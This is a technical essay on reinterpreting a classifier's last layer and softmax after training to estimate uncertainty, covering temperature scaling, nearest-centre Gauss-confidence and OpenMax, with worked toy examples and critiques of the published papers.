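# Reinterpreting the last layer and softmax after training to estimate uncertainty

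## What the last layer and softmax compute, and what they leave undetermined

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes after training on examples with known labels. Most of its layers turn the input into a list of numbers, which the last layer and a function called softmax turn into one probability per class. The highest of these probabilities often overstates how far the answer can be trusted. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed several ways to correct this measure or replace it without retraining the whole network. Starting from the same few lines of algebra, they interpret the last layer and softmax as part of a fuller probabilistic model, in which, for example, classes are clusters around a centre, or outputs are energies or amounts of evidence.

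### From embedding to probabilities

The embedding z is the vector that the network computes just before its last layer. In a large image network it can have a couple of thousand coordinates. The last layer holds a weight vector w_k and a number b_k, the bias, for each class k, and from them it computes one score per class:

s_k = w_k·z + b_k

These scores are the logits. Softmax exponentiates them and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

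p(k|z) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the probability softmax gives that class is the softmax confidence. Training adjusts the weights of all layers to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative log probability that softmax gives the correct label, averaged over the training examples.

The ratio of the probabilities of classes k and j is exp(s_k − s_j), so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, but multiplying every logit by 5 also multiplies the differences by 5, which raises each ratio to the fifth power.

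This can be checked by hand in a small example with three classes, two-coordinate embeddings, no biases, and the weight vectors (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3). The weight vectors all have length 2 and point 120 degrees apart. The embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0.1, 0) all point in the same direction as the first weight vector. The logits at A are 2, −1 and −1, which gives class 1 a probability of about 0.91. At B they are 8, −4 and −4, and the probability is about 0.99999. At C they are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and class 1 is still the most likely, but its probability is only about 0.40, not far above the one third that a three-way tie would give.

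Moving outward beyond B brings the confidence still closer to 1, and *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) derives the same limit for any direction in which one logit outgrows the rest. The calculation does not depend on whether the training data contained anything near B.

### Two reasons to be unsure, and how to score a detector

A prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, and a thousand more scrawled digits would not settle which. *JUCAL* (2026) traces this kind of uncertainty to label noise and overlapping classes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little information in the training data about similar inputs, and it should shrink as more data come in. Someone who knew the true class probabilities for an input would have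 no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were fifty-fifty.

The border between the two is partly a matter of convention. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model and features. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case that fits neither description, in which no amount of ordinary training data removes the uncertainty but a single observation of a different kind does. The rough distinction is still useful for a classifier's last layer, because softmax confidence is one number and we would like to learn at least two things from it.

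Lack of data matters most for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as an image of a class absent from the training set. *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* (Qian, Liang and Adams, 2025) includes a picture of a house number that a network trained on animals, plants and everyday objects labeled "tiger" with 80 percent confidence.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately perturbed, usually too slightly to notice, to make the network get the label or the confidence wrong. An oblivious attacker targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attacker also targets the defender's uncertainty score. Label-preserving attacks change the confidence but not the predicted class.

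Researchers usually grade an uncertainty score by how well it separates two groups of inputs, such as ordinary and OOD inputs. AUROC is the probability that the score correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair, one from each group. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set to let 95 percent of ordinary inputs pass, so lower is better.

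Plain softmax confidence is the standard baseline for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and its quality varies a lot with the test. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) report results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.93 when the OOD inputs were house numbers and 0.62 when they were celebrity faces.

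Calibration is a separate matter. A classifier is well calibrated if, of 100 predictions that it makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins. A low ECE on ordinary test data is also, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn, a weak predictor of how the confidence behaves once the inputs change.

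### Temperature scaling: one number fitted afterwards

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured miscalibration across image and document classifiers and found ECE values typically between 4 and 10 percent. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, and nearly all of that error was overconfidence. On the same data, the confidence of a much older five-layer design roughly matched its accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost every training example correctly, after which training can still reduce the cross-entropy by raising confidence.

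Their remedy is the simplest post-hoc change there is, post-hoc meaning that one applies it after training. Divide every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

p_T(k|z) = exp(s_k/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them less so. One chooses T by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled examples not used in training, with the network held fixed, which takes a fraction of a second. Choosing T this way cut ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 percent for the 110-layer network, and from 6.28 to 1.99 percent for a 161-layer network on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The only dataset where it did not help was a set of news articles on which ECE was already below 1 percent.

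When Guo and colleagues fitted a full linear map on the logits instead of a single number, the CIFAR-100 network's ECE rose to 25.49 percent and its error rate rose from 27.83 to 38.77 percent, because a map with that many parameters overfits a small held-out set.

There is also a theoretical argument for the form of the correction. Guo and colleagues derive it from the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most spread-out probabilities that agree with what one knows. Write s_ik for the logit of class k on held-out example i, y_i for the true class, and q_i(k) for the probabilities to be found. The one thing to respect, apart from each q_i summing to one, is a balance between the logits of the true classes and the logits that q leads one to expect:

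Σ_i s_i,y_i = Σ_i Σ_k q_i(k) s_ik

The total entropy −Σ_i Σ_k q_i(k) log q_i(k) can be maximised under this balance condition using a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives log q_i(k) = λ s_ik plus a term that is the same for every class. After normalising, q_i(k) is exp(λ s_ik) / Σ_j exp(λ s_ij), which is softmax at temperature T = 1/λ. Setting the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to 1/T to zero gives the same balance condition, so maximising entropy and minimising cross-entropy select the same temperature.

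This argument explains why the answer has the form of a softmax when the balance of logits is the only condition imposed, but not why there should be a single T. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) applies the same argument with a similar condition for each image, or for each location within an image, and obtains a separate temperature for each.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, add a geometric interpretation that does not depend on the balance condition. For a given input, and ignoring ties, the rescaled probabilities are the closest to the original ones among all those with the same entropy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They also show that entropy never falls when T rises, and that the fit has a unique optimum if the network gets at least one held-out example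 wrong. If it gets them all right, the best T is zero and every prediction becomes certain. This is a real risk with a small held-out set.

Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order. It therefore can't correct a wrong label, and an attack that flips the label flips it at any temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a linear map of the logits that always preserves the predicted class must be a temperature scaling plus a shift common to all classes. Softmax ignores the shift, so such a map can do no more than temperature scaling. In the toy case, T = 2 lowers the confidence at A from 0.91 to 0.69 and at C from 0.40 to 0.37. The confidence at B is still 0.995, the highest of the three, and the procedure doesn't measure how far B is from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly list post-hoc calibration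 as an improvement only for familiar inputs, and one that degrades when the data shift.

Qian, Liang and Adams loosened the restriction to one number. They pass every logit through the same increasing curve,

g(s) = −(c/a) · log(1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

whose slope is close to c for low logits and falls towards zero for high ones. The parameter a sets how sharply the slope falls and b sets where. In their preferred version c is the factor 1/T from ordinary temperature scaling, so the curve shrinks every difference between logits at least as much as temperature scaling does, and shrinks differences among high logits more.

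The 2025 generalisation was tested on five networks trained on CIFAR-100. The curves were fitted on 8,000 held-out images, then ECE was measured on another 2,000 and AUROC against house numbers and pictures of classrooms. The new curves had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all five networks, but slightly more underconfidence. On OOD detection, the preferred version only matched temperature scaling. A variant with no limit on the slope did worse at detection, and on one network it was slightly worse than no correction. The curves are increasing, so they never change the predicted class.

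### The common factor h(z)

Up to here softmax has been a formula for the probability of a class given an embedding. To learn whether an embedding is unusual, one needs the opposite quantity, the density p(z|k) with which members of class k produce the embedding z. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(k|z) = p(z|k) p(k) / Σ_j p(z|j) p(j)

where p(k) is the share of class k in the data. Suppose that for every class

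p(z|k) p(k) = h(z) · exp(w_k·z + b_k)

with the same function h in each case. Put this into Bayes' rule, and h(z) appears once in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels, and what remains is softmax.

The converse holds as well. Suppose softmax gives the true class probabilities, and let p(z) be the density of embeddings over all classes together. Then

p(z|k) p(k) = p(k|z) p(z) = exp(w_k·z + b_k) · [ p(z) / Σ_j exp(w_j·z + b_j) ]

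The term in brackets is h(z), which is the same for every class k. So softmax is the correct posterior exactly when the class densities have this form.

*Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (Matsuda and Hyvärinen, 2018) derives the result slightly differently, using densities of images. It divides the softmax probability of one class by that of another, does the same with Bayes' rule, and equates the two ratios. It concludes that a softmax classifier implicitly assumes an exponential family, a set of densities that share one base function and differ only in an exponential term. It describes the base function, h, as "totally unknown".

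The assumption that every class shares the same h is substantial. *A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) gives the log-odds between two classes whose base functions may differ, and the formula includes the difference between those functions unless they are equal. The assumption fails, for example, when one class forms a tight round cluster and another a wide one. The logarithm of their density ratio then contains the squared length of z, which no linear last layer on z can reproduce.

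Even if the assumption holds, training on labels does not determine h. The cross-entropy depends on the network only through the softmax probabilities, which depend only on ratios between classes. Raising h in one region and lowering it in another scales all the class densities together, so the loss does not change. The only constraints are that h cannot be negative and that each class density must integrate to one, so the integral of h(z)·exp(w_k·z + b_k) must equal p(k). With three classes, this gives only three equations for h, which can take a different value at every z.

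The same freedom appears in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves the softmax output unchanged, and that number can differ between inputs, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes. In the formula above, adding c(z) to every logit has the same effect as multiplying h(z) by exp(c(z)). Grathwohl and colleagues call this an "extra degree of freedom" and use it to define a density over inputs.

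The labels do not directly set the common level of an ordinary trained network's logits. For any example, the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average of the last layer's weight vectors at its random initial value. Methods that depend on the absolute size of the logits are therefore affected by an arbitrary common level. For example, adding a constant to every logit changes the output of Qian and colleagues' curves but not the output of temperature scaling.

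### Is B typical of its class or an outlier?

In the toy case one can write down two different functions h and watch softmax fail to distinguish them. Let h(z) be proportional to exp(−|z|²/(2v)), where v is a positive number of one's own choosing. Completing the square gives

w_k·z − |z|²/(2v) = −|z − v·w_k|²/(2v) + v·|w_k|²/2

All three weight vectors have the same length, so the final term is the same for every class. Each class is then a Gaussian cluster centred at v·w_k with variance v in every direction, and the three classes are equally common.

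With v = 1/2, the centre of class 1 is (1, 0), which is A. B lies three units away, and only about one member of class 1 in 8,000 falls that far out. With v = 2, the centre moves to (4, 0), which is B, so B is the most typical member of class 1 and A is somewhat away from the centre. The weights and softmax probabilities are exactly the same in both cases.

| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Confidence at T = 2 | Share of class 1 farther from its centre, v = 1/2 | Share of class 1 farther from its centre, v = 2 |
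|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.69 | 100% | 11% |
| B = (4, 0) | 0.99999 | 0.995 | 0.01% | 100% |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 44% | 2% |

Low confidence has no single meaning either, because the confidence of 0.40 at C fits two different situations. With v = 1/2, the three clusters overlap around C, and the total density there is almost the same as at A. Inputs like C are then common and truly ambiguous, and more data would not help much. With v = 2, the clusters are farther apart, C lies in the gap between them, and the total density there is about one eighteenth of the density at B. The classifier has then had comparatively few examples near C to learn from.

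Nothing requires h to be Gaussian. A reinterpretation that uses density must either assume a shape for h or fit a density to the embeddings of the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that a single fit generally can't give both the best classifier and the best density. For a model with one Gaussian per class, it can do so only if the classes are perfectly separated in the embedding space. Otherwise a softmax layer classifies better, and a mixture of Gaussians fitted purely as a density describes the embeddings better. This is an argument for keeping the trained softmax and adding a separate density model.

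Sometimes we don't need to know h. Matsuda and Hyvärinen wanted to sort 25,000 unlabelled photographs of dogs and cats into two groups, using the embeddings of a network trained on ImageNet. They fitted the two groups by contrasting the new photographs with 186,125 of the network's own training images. They assumed that both collections share the same h, so it cancels from the comparison. But the result is again a set of ratios, which give the odds that a photograph belongs to one group or the other. Without a density, we can't tell whether that photograph is an ordinary member of its group or, like B in the world where v = 1/2, one in 8,000.

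## Softmax as assignment to the nearest class centre

One simple way to estimate uncertainty that softmax doesn't capture is to give each class a centre in the embedding space and trust a prediction less the farther the embedding lies from that centre. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, argue that a trained last layer already contains such centres. They prove that the network predicts the class whose centre, computed from the weights, is nearest to the embedding, and they compute a new confidence score from the distance to that centre. The proof is correct after small repairs, but it holds for many different sets of centres, and the score depends heavily on which set one uses.

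### The largest logit belongs to the nearest centre

Leave the biases out at first. Add the same vector v to every weight vector, and call the results Z_k = w_k + v. Every logit then rises by v·z, so the predicted class and the softmax probabilities stay as they were. Now choose v so that all the Z_k have the same length. The squared distance from an embedding to Z_k is

|z − Z_k|² = |z|² − 2 z·Z_k + |Z_k|²

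The first and last terms are the same for every class, the last because of the choice of v. The distance is therefore smallest for the class with the largest z·Z_k, which is the class with the largest logit. This is the first theorem of Hess and colleagues.

It remains to find v. Setting |w_1 + v|² equal to |w_k + v|² and cancelling |v|² gives one linear equation for each class after the first:

2(w_1 − w_k)·v = |w_k|² − |w_1|²

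With c classes there are c − 1 equations, so the theorem requires an embedding with at least c − 1 coordinates. Strictly, the weight vectors must also avoid some special positions. For example, three of them on one line cannot be made equally long, because no circle or sphere passes through three points on a line. A network with 512 embedding coordinates and ten classes has only nine equations for 512 unknowns. With ImageNet's thousand classes, it would have 999 equations and usually no solution.

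Hess and colleagues handle biases by appending a 1 to every embedding and b_k to every weight vector. The centres then lie in a space with one more dimension, and an embedding whose last coordinate is always 1 may be unable to reach them. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, instead choose v to absorb the biases, which is always possible if the weight vectors are linearly independent. The sum |Z_k|² + 2b_k must then be the same for every class, so the centres generally differ in length. In return, the softmax probabilities themselves become a comparison of distances:

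p(k|z) = exp(−½|z − Z_k|²) / Σ_j exp(−½|z − Z_j|²)

This is the Gaussian reading of the toy case with variance 1.

Hess and colleagues believed that nobody had derived the link before. In fact Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, had already rewritten each logit as a squared distance to half the weight vector:

w_k·z + b_k = |z|² − |z − w_k/2|² + b_k + |w_k|²/4

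The last two terms add an offset that differs between classes, so the class with the nearest centre does not always get the highest probability. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning as Cluster-induced Voronoi Diagrams*, show that the resulting partition of the space is a power diagram, which reduces to nearest-centre cells if b_k = −|w_k|²/4 for every class. The 2020 theorem adds the shift v, which removes the offset without any such condition on the trained weights.

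The "k-means" in the title claims more than the proof delivers. The k-means algorithm alternates between two steps: it assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. The theorem covers only the first step, and nothing in it puts Z_k at the mean of class k. Singh and colleagues expect the two to differ. Seddik and Tamaazousti (2022), in *Neural Networks Classify Through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations*, do find that the weight vectors tend towards the class means during training, but only for certain activation functions. (The related gathering of embeddings around their class means late in training goes by the name of neural collapse.)

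### Cones, and centres that slide along them

When the centres have equal length and there are no biases, each class occupies a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying an embedding z by a positive number scales all the products z·Z_k equally and doesn't change their order.

In the toy case the weight vectors have equal length, so v is zero and the weight vectors are the centres. The cones are three 120-degree sectors, and A, B and C all lie on the axis of the first. A is one unit short of that sector's centre, (2, 0), and B is two units past it, yet B has the higher softmax confidence.

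The centres can slide in the same way. Replace every Z_k by t·Z_k, where t is any positive number:

|z − t·Z_k|² = |z|² − 2t z·Z_k + t²|Z_k|²

The nearest class stays the same whatever t is, so the weights don't determine how far any embedding is from its centre. If the embedding has more than c − 1 coordinates, they don't determine the direction of the centres either, because one can add to v any vector at right angles to all the differences between weight vectors and the Z_k remain equal in length to one another. With 512 coordinates and ten classes, that leaves 503 dimensions to choose from. This ambiguity in the centres is the geometric form of the unknown common factor h(z).

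### How large must a perturbation be?

The second theorem of Hess and colleagues concerns an attacker who adds a perturbation Δ to an input x and so changes the predicted class from k to l. Write f(x) for the embedding of x. The bound uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the layers up to the embedding can stretch the distance between two inputs. The theorem states that

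|Δ| ≥ ( |Z_l − Z_k| − |f(x+Δ) − Z_l| − |f(x) − Z_k| ) / L

By the triangle inequality, the path from Z_k to f(x), then to f(x+Δ), then to Z_l is at least as long as the straight line from Z_k to Z_l. Its middle leg is at most L·|Δ|, and rearranging gives the bound. A small perturbation can therefore change the predicted class only if L is large, the two centres are close together, or at least one of the two embeddings is far from its centre. Because of the third possibility, Hess and colleagues want embeddings to be close to their centres.

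That inference is weak because the proof never uses the fact that Z_k and Z_l are centres. The inequality holds for any two points in the embedding space. In the toy case, the centres are 3.46 apart. A must move at least 0.87 to leave its cone, and the bound for this move guarantees 0.66/L. B must move at least 3.46, four times as far, but its bound is −0.54/L, which guarantees nothing. If we slide the centres outward to twice their length, the classifier stays the same, but the bound for B becomes 3.46/L, which is exactly the distance to the edge of the cone divided by L.

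Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had a bound without this problem. If s_k and s_l are the logits of the unperturbed input, then

|Δ| ≥ (s_k − s_l) / ( L·|w_k − w_l| )

The logit difference divided by |w_k − w_l| is the distance from the embedding to the boundary between the two classes, so the bound gives 0.87/L for A and 3.46/L for B. Distance from the boundary therefore protects an embedding, and lying beyond the centre doesn't reduce that protection. The bound also requires only the clean input, whereas the 2020 bound contains the perturbed embedding, which is unknown before the attack.

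Neither bound is much use unless L is known, and for large networks only loose upper bounds on it are practical. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) computed a bound of 733 for a small convolutional network, while the largest stretch observed between pairs of CIFAR-10 test images was 2.25.

Two centres of equal length are farthest apart when they point in opposite directions, so Hess and colleagues are wrong in general when they remark that such centres are farthest apart when orthogonal. The three centres in the toy case, at 120 degrees, are 3.46 apart, while orthogonal ones would be 2.83 apart. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) looks for the best placement of equal-length class means by minimising the cosines between them, which can be negative. The remark is correct if no coordinate can be negative, since two such vectors are never more than 90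 degrees apart. Many networks produce non-negative embeddings because they end in the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, but the centres Z_k from the first theorem can still have negative coordinates. The error is small when there are many classes. With ten, centres in the best arrangement are only about 5 percent farther apart than orthogonal ones.

### Gauss-confidence

The proposed score for class k, with centre C_k, is the Gauss-confidence:

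κ_k(z) = exp(−|z − C_k|²)

The Gauss-confidence of a class is 1 at the class centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores are not normalised across classes, so they need not sum to one and can all be close to zero at once. With softmax, the largest of ten class probabilities is always at least 0.1. Hess and colleagues use this value as a threshold, treating an input as an outlier if the Gauss-confidence of its predicted class is below 0.1, which happens when the embedding is more than about 1.5 units from the centre.

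Since the weights allow the centres to slide, they allow very different scores:

| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Gauss-confidence, centre (2, 0) | Gauss-confidence, centre (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.0001 |
| B = (4, 0) | 0.99999 | 0.018 | 1 |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.027 | 0.0000002 |

With the first centre, only A passes the threshold, and with the second, only B does.

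The formula also has no width parameter. If we multiply all embeddings by ten and divide the last layer's weights by ten, every logit stays the same, but all distances become ten times as large and nearly every Gauss-confidence falls to zero. Older distance-based classifiers, called radial basis function networks, set a width for each centre from the data around it, as *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) describes. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) instead trains networks whose class probabilities depend only on the ratios of the distances to the centres, so the unit of length doesn't matter. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends this invariance to other measures of distance. But such probabilities still sum to one, so they can't be low for every class.

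Hess and colleagues ultimately use the mean training embedding of each class as its centre. They don't take the centres from the weights because, they point out, a ReLU network may never produce an embedding near a centre with negative coordinates. This determines the centres from training data rather than from the theorem, and it leaves the width at whatever scale the network has.

After computing the class means, the full method retrains the hidden layers to minimise the squared distance between each training embedding and the mean of its class. The paper calls the result a Gauss network. Its embeddings differ from those of the original network, so the method is not purely post-hoc.

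### Gauss networks under attack

In their main test, Hess and colleagues attacked two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, with three runs of each network. The attack changes a single pixel and succeeds if the most harmful change found makes the network misclassify the image.

| Network | Test accuracy | Average confidence | Successful attacks | Average confidence in those errors |
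|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary | 92.5–93.0% | 0.97 | 44–52% | 0.79–0.84 |
| VGG16, Gauss | 92.7–93.1% | 0.70–0.81 | 13–18% | 0.59–0.70 |
| ResNet18, ordinary | 94.4–95.0% | 0.98 | 33–34% | 0.76–0.79 |
| ResNet18, Gauss | 94.2–94.8% | 0.74–0.76 | 5–7% | 0.49–0.63 |

The confidences are softmax values for the ordinary networks and Gauss-confidences for the others, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The success rate fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, with almost the same accuracy.

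How much of this is real resistance depends on how the paper counts images below the 0.1 threshold. It doesn't state the rule, but it later asks whether softmax would "also" have a low threshold that reduces the attack rate if only attacks above it count. This implies that an attack on a Gauss network counts only if the wrong class has a Gauss-confidence of at least 0.1. If so, some of the attacks counted as failures did change the label, but the network rejected the image. The same rule wouldn't lower the attack rate for an ordinary network, because its highest softmax confidence over ten classes is never below 0.1.

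Hess and colleagues answer that a softmax threshold would have to be above 0.5 to make a difference, because the softmax confidences of the attacked images lie mostly between 0.5 and 1. I'd call this answer incomplete

Unaltered images have an average softmax confidence of 0.97 or 0.98, so even a threshold of 0.9 might reject many attacks while rejecting few unaltered images. A fair comparison would set the thresholds for softmax confidence and Gauss-confidence to reject the same share of unaltered images, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper also changes the network and the score together. It doesn't report the Gauss-confidence of an untouched network or the softmax confidence of a retrained one, so we can't tell how much the reinterpretation contributed.

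The second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The Gauss network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's, and the gap widened as the shifts grew, although both eventually did badly. Confidence in wrong answers also rose with the size of the shift, approaching the average confidence on the test set, which was 0.98 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for the Gauss network. So under strong perturbations, misclassified digits had about the same Gauss-confidence as ordinary digits, and the score could no longer be used to detect errors.

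The paper's only evidence on unfamiliar inputs is an illustration in which ordinary networks generally classified a noise image with a confidence above 0.9, while the Gauss-confidence was close to zero. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar score more thoroughly. Its network learns the centres and embeddings together from the start, and its score has an adjustable width. With clothing pictures as the familiar inputs and digits as the OOD inputs, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.843 for an ordinary softmax network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar inputs and house numbers as the OOD inputs, it did worse than softmax, at 0.861 against 0.906.

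van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that training had pulled such varied images onto each centre that the network lost the differences between them, so unfamiliar images could land there too. A penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input raised the AUROC to 0.927. Gauss networks also pull embeddings towards centres, but without such a penalty.

Neither of the attacks on Gauss networks was designed to produce a wrong class with a high Gauss-confidence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a similar network, which Pang and colleagues had trained to gather embeddings around fixed centres. The attack directly reduced the distance to a wrong centre. The closer an attack brings the embedding to a wrong centre, the higher the Gauss-confidence of that centre's class. The attack brought the network's accuracy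 on CIFAR-10 below 0.5 percent. For comparison, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives 74 percent as the best accuracy under attack on that dataset, for a network trained on adversarial examples.

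## OpenMax: adding an "unknown" class from distances between logits

Before Gauss networks, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which also judges an image by its distance from class means. OpenMax measures these distances between vectors of logits and uses them to replace the softmax, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. It is designed for open-set recognition, the task of classifying images from known classes while rejecting images of classes that were missing from the training data. OpenMax adds a class called "unknown" and moves part of the known classes' logits to it when the logits as a whole look unusual.

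### The algorithm

OpenMax first needs a description of each class. For class k, take the training images that the network classifies correctly and write down the vector of all logits for each one. (Bendale and Boult call this the activation vector of the penultimate layer.) The average of these vectors is the class mean m_k. Then compute the distance from each vector to m_k, keep only the largest distances, say 20 of them, and fit a Weibull distribution to those:

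F_k(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_k)/λ_k)^κ_k)

for d above τ_k, and zero below it. The fit sets the shift τ_k, the scale λ_k and the shape κ_k. F_k(d) is close to 0 at ordinary distances and close to 1 at distances that are extreme even for the edge of the class.

For a new image with logit vector s, rank the classes by logit and revise the top α of them. The class at rank i gets the weight

ω_k = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · F_k(|s − m_k|)

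and every class below the top α keeps a weight of 1. The revised logits, with the unknown class numbered 0, are

ŝ_k = ω_k s_k  and  ŝ_0 = Σ_k (1 − ω_k) s_k

so the sum of all logits stays the same. An ordinary softmax over the enlarged list gives the probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε. The fraction (α − i)/α makes the largest cut at the top of the ranking, because Bendale and Boult expected F_k to be a meaningful probability only for the first few ranks.

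The paper's printed formula for ω_k contains exp(…), but the text describes using the Weibull probability, which is 1 − exp(…). Implemented as printed, the formula shrinks the logits of the most typical images and leaves those of remote images unchanged. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) reprint the formula in the same form.

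### An example with invented numbers

This example reuses the three-class toy case and assumes that A is the average member of class 1, with the other two classes placed symmetrically. The class means are then (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). The made-up Weibull parameters are τ = 0, λ = 4 and κ = 4 for every class, and α is 3.

B has the logits 8, −4 and −4, which lie 7.35 from the mean of class 1, so F_1 is almost exactly 1. Class 1 has rank 1 and gets the weight 1/3. Classes 2 and 3 tie, and if class 2 takes rank 2, its weight is 2/3. The revised logits are 2.67, −2.67 and −4, and the unknown class gets the logit 5.33 − 1.33 = 4.

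| Embedding | Distance to mean of class 1 | F_1 | Softmax confidence | OpenMax, class 1 | OpenMax, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| B = (4, 0) | 7.35 | 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| C = (0.1, 0) | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

OpenMax rejects B, even though softmax was almost certain of its class. The trained weights weren't enough to tell whether B was typical or an outlier, so OpenMax uses the class mean from the training data. The probability of 0.25 for the unknown class at C means much less. OpenMax moves almost nothing to the unknown class there, so the unknown logit is about zero, but the other logits are no higher and the unknown class gets as much probability as each of the others.

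More generally, OpenMax multiplies logits, so its output depends on their common level, which training on labels leaves arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit for every image doesn't change softmax or any of the distances, but it raises the probability of "unknown" at B from 0.79 to 0.99. Subtracting 5 instead lowers it to 0.12, and OpenMax accepts B as a member of class 1. When OpenMax scales a negative logit toward zero, it even lowers the logit of the unknown class.

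Bendale and Boult offer a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, the risk of accepting inputs far from the training data, with distance measured between logit vectors. The proof relies on the probabilities changing monotonically as distance grows, which doesn't always hold with negative logits. Suppose there are three classes, α = 3, and the logits are t, −3t and −3t. As t grows, the logit vector moves arbitrarily far from every class mean and all the F_k approach 1. The revised logits then approach t/3, −2t and −3t, and the unknown class's logit approaches −t/3, so the probability of the unknown class goes to zero.

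### Why extreme values, and what the fit requires

A simple cutoff on distance would need a different value for each class, because some classes are more spread out than others. Bendale and Boult wanted a probability that adapts to each class, and they took it from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from the same distribution. If that maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, the limit belongs to one of three families (Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull), whatever the original distribution. It may therefore be possible to model the largest distances in a class without knowing how the rest are distributed.

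The theorem fits the procedure only loosely, because it describes the maxima of many separate samples, while OpenMax uses the 20 largest distances from a single sample. A second theorem covers values above a high threshold and leads to a different family, the generalised Pareto distribution. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, a later paper by Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, again including Boult, switched to this distribution.

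Neither theorem shows that distance from the mean is the right measure. That requires each class to form one group around its mean. If a class forms two separate groups, its mean lies between them and resembles neither. Bendale and Boult considered this problem for sharks, which look very different from the side than with open jaws. They argued that both views should still raise the logits of the same related classes, and left models with several centres per class to future work. Mahdavi and Carvalho object that cross-entropy training doesn't gather a class around its mean, and that nothing in training makes the chosen distance the right one for logit space.

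The case for using logits is that they form a pattern. A photograph of a great white shark should also raise the logits for hammerheads, tiger sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. A fooling image, built to get a high score for one class without looking like anything, often lacks the rest of the pattern. But OpenMax can't detect some changes in the embedding. The difference between two logit vectors is the last layer's weight matrix applied to the difference between their embeddings, so if the embedding has more coordinates than there are classes, it can move in some directions without changing any logit. Yoshihashi and colleagues make a related criticism, that training doesn't encourage logits to retain information about the image beyond its class.

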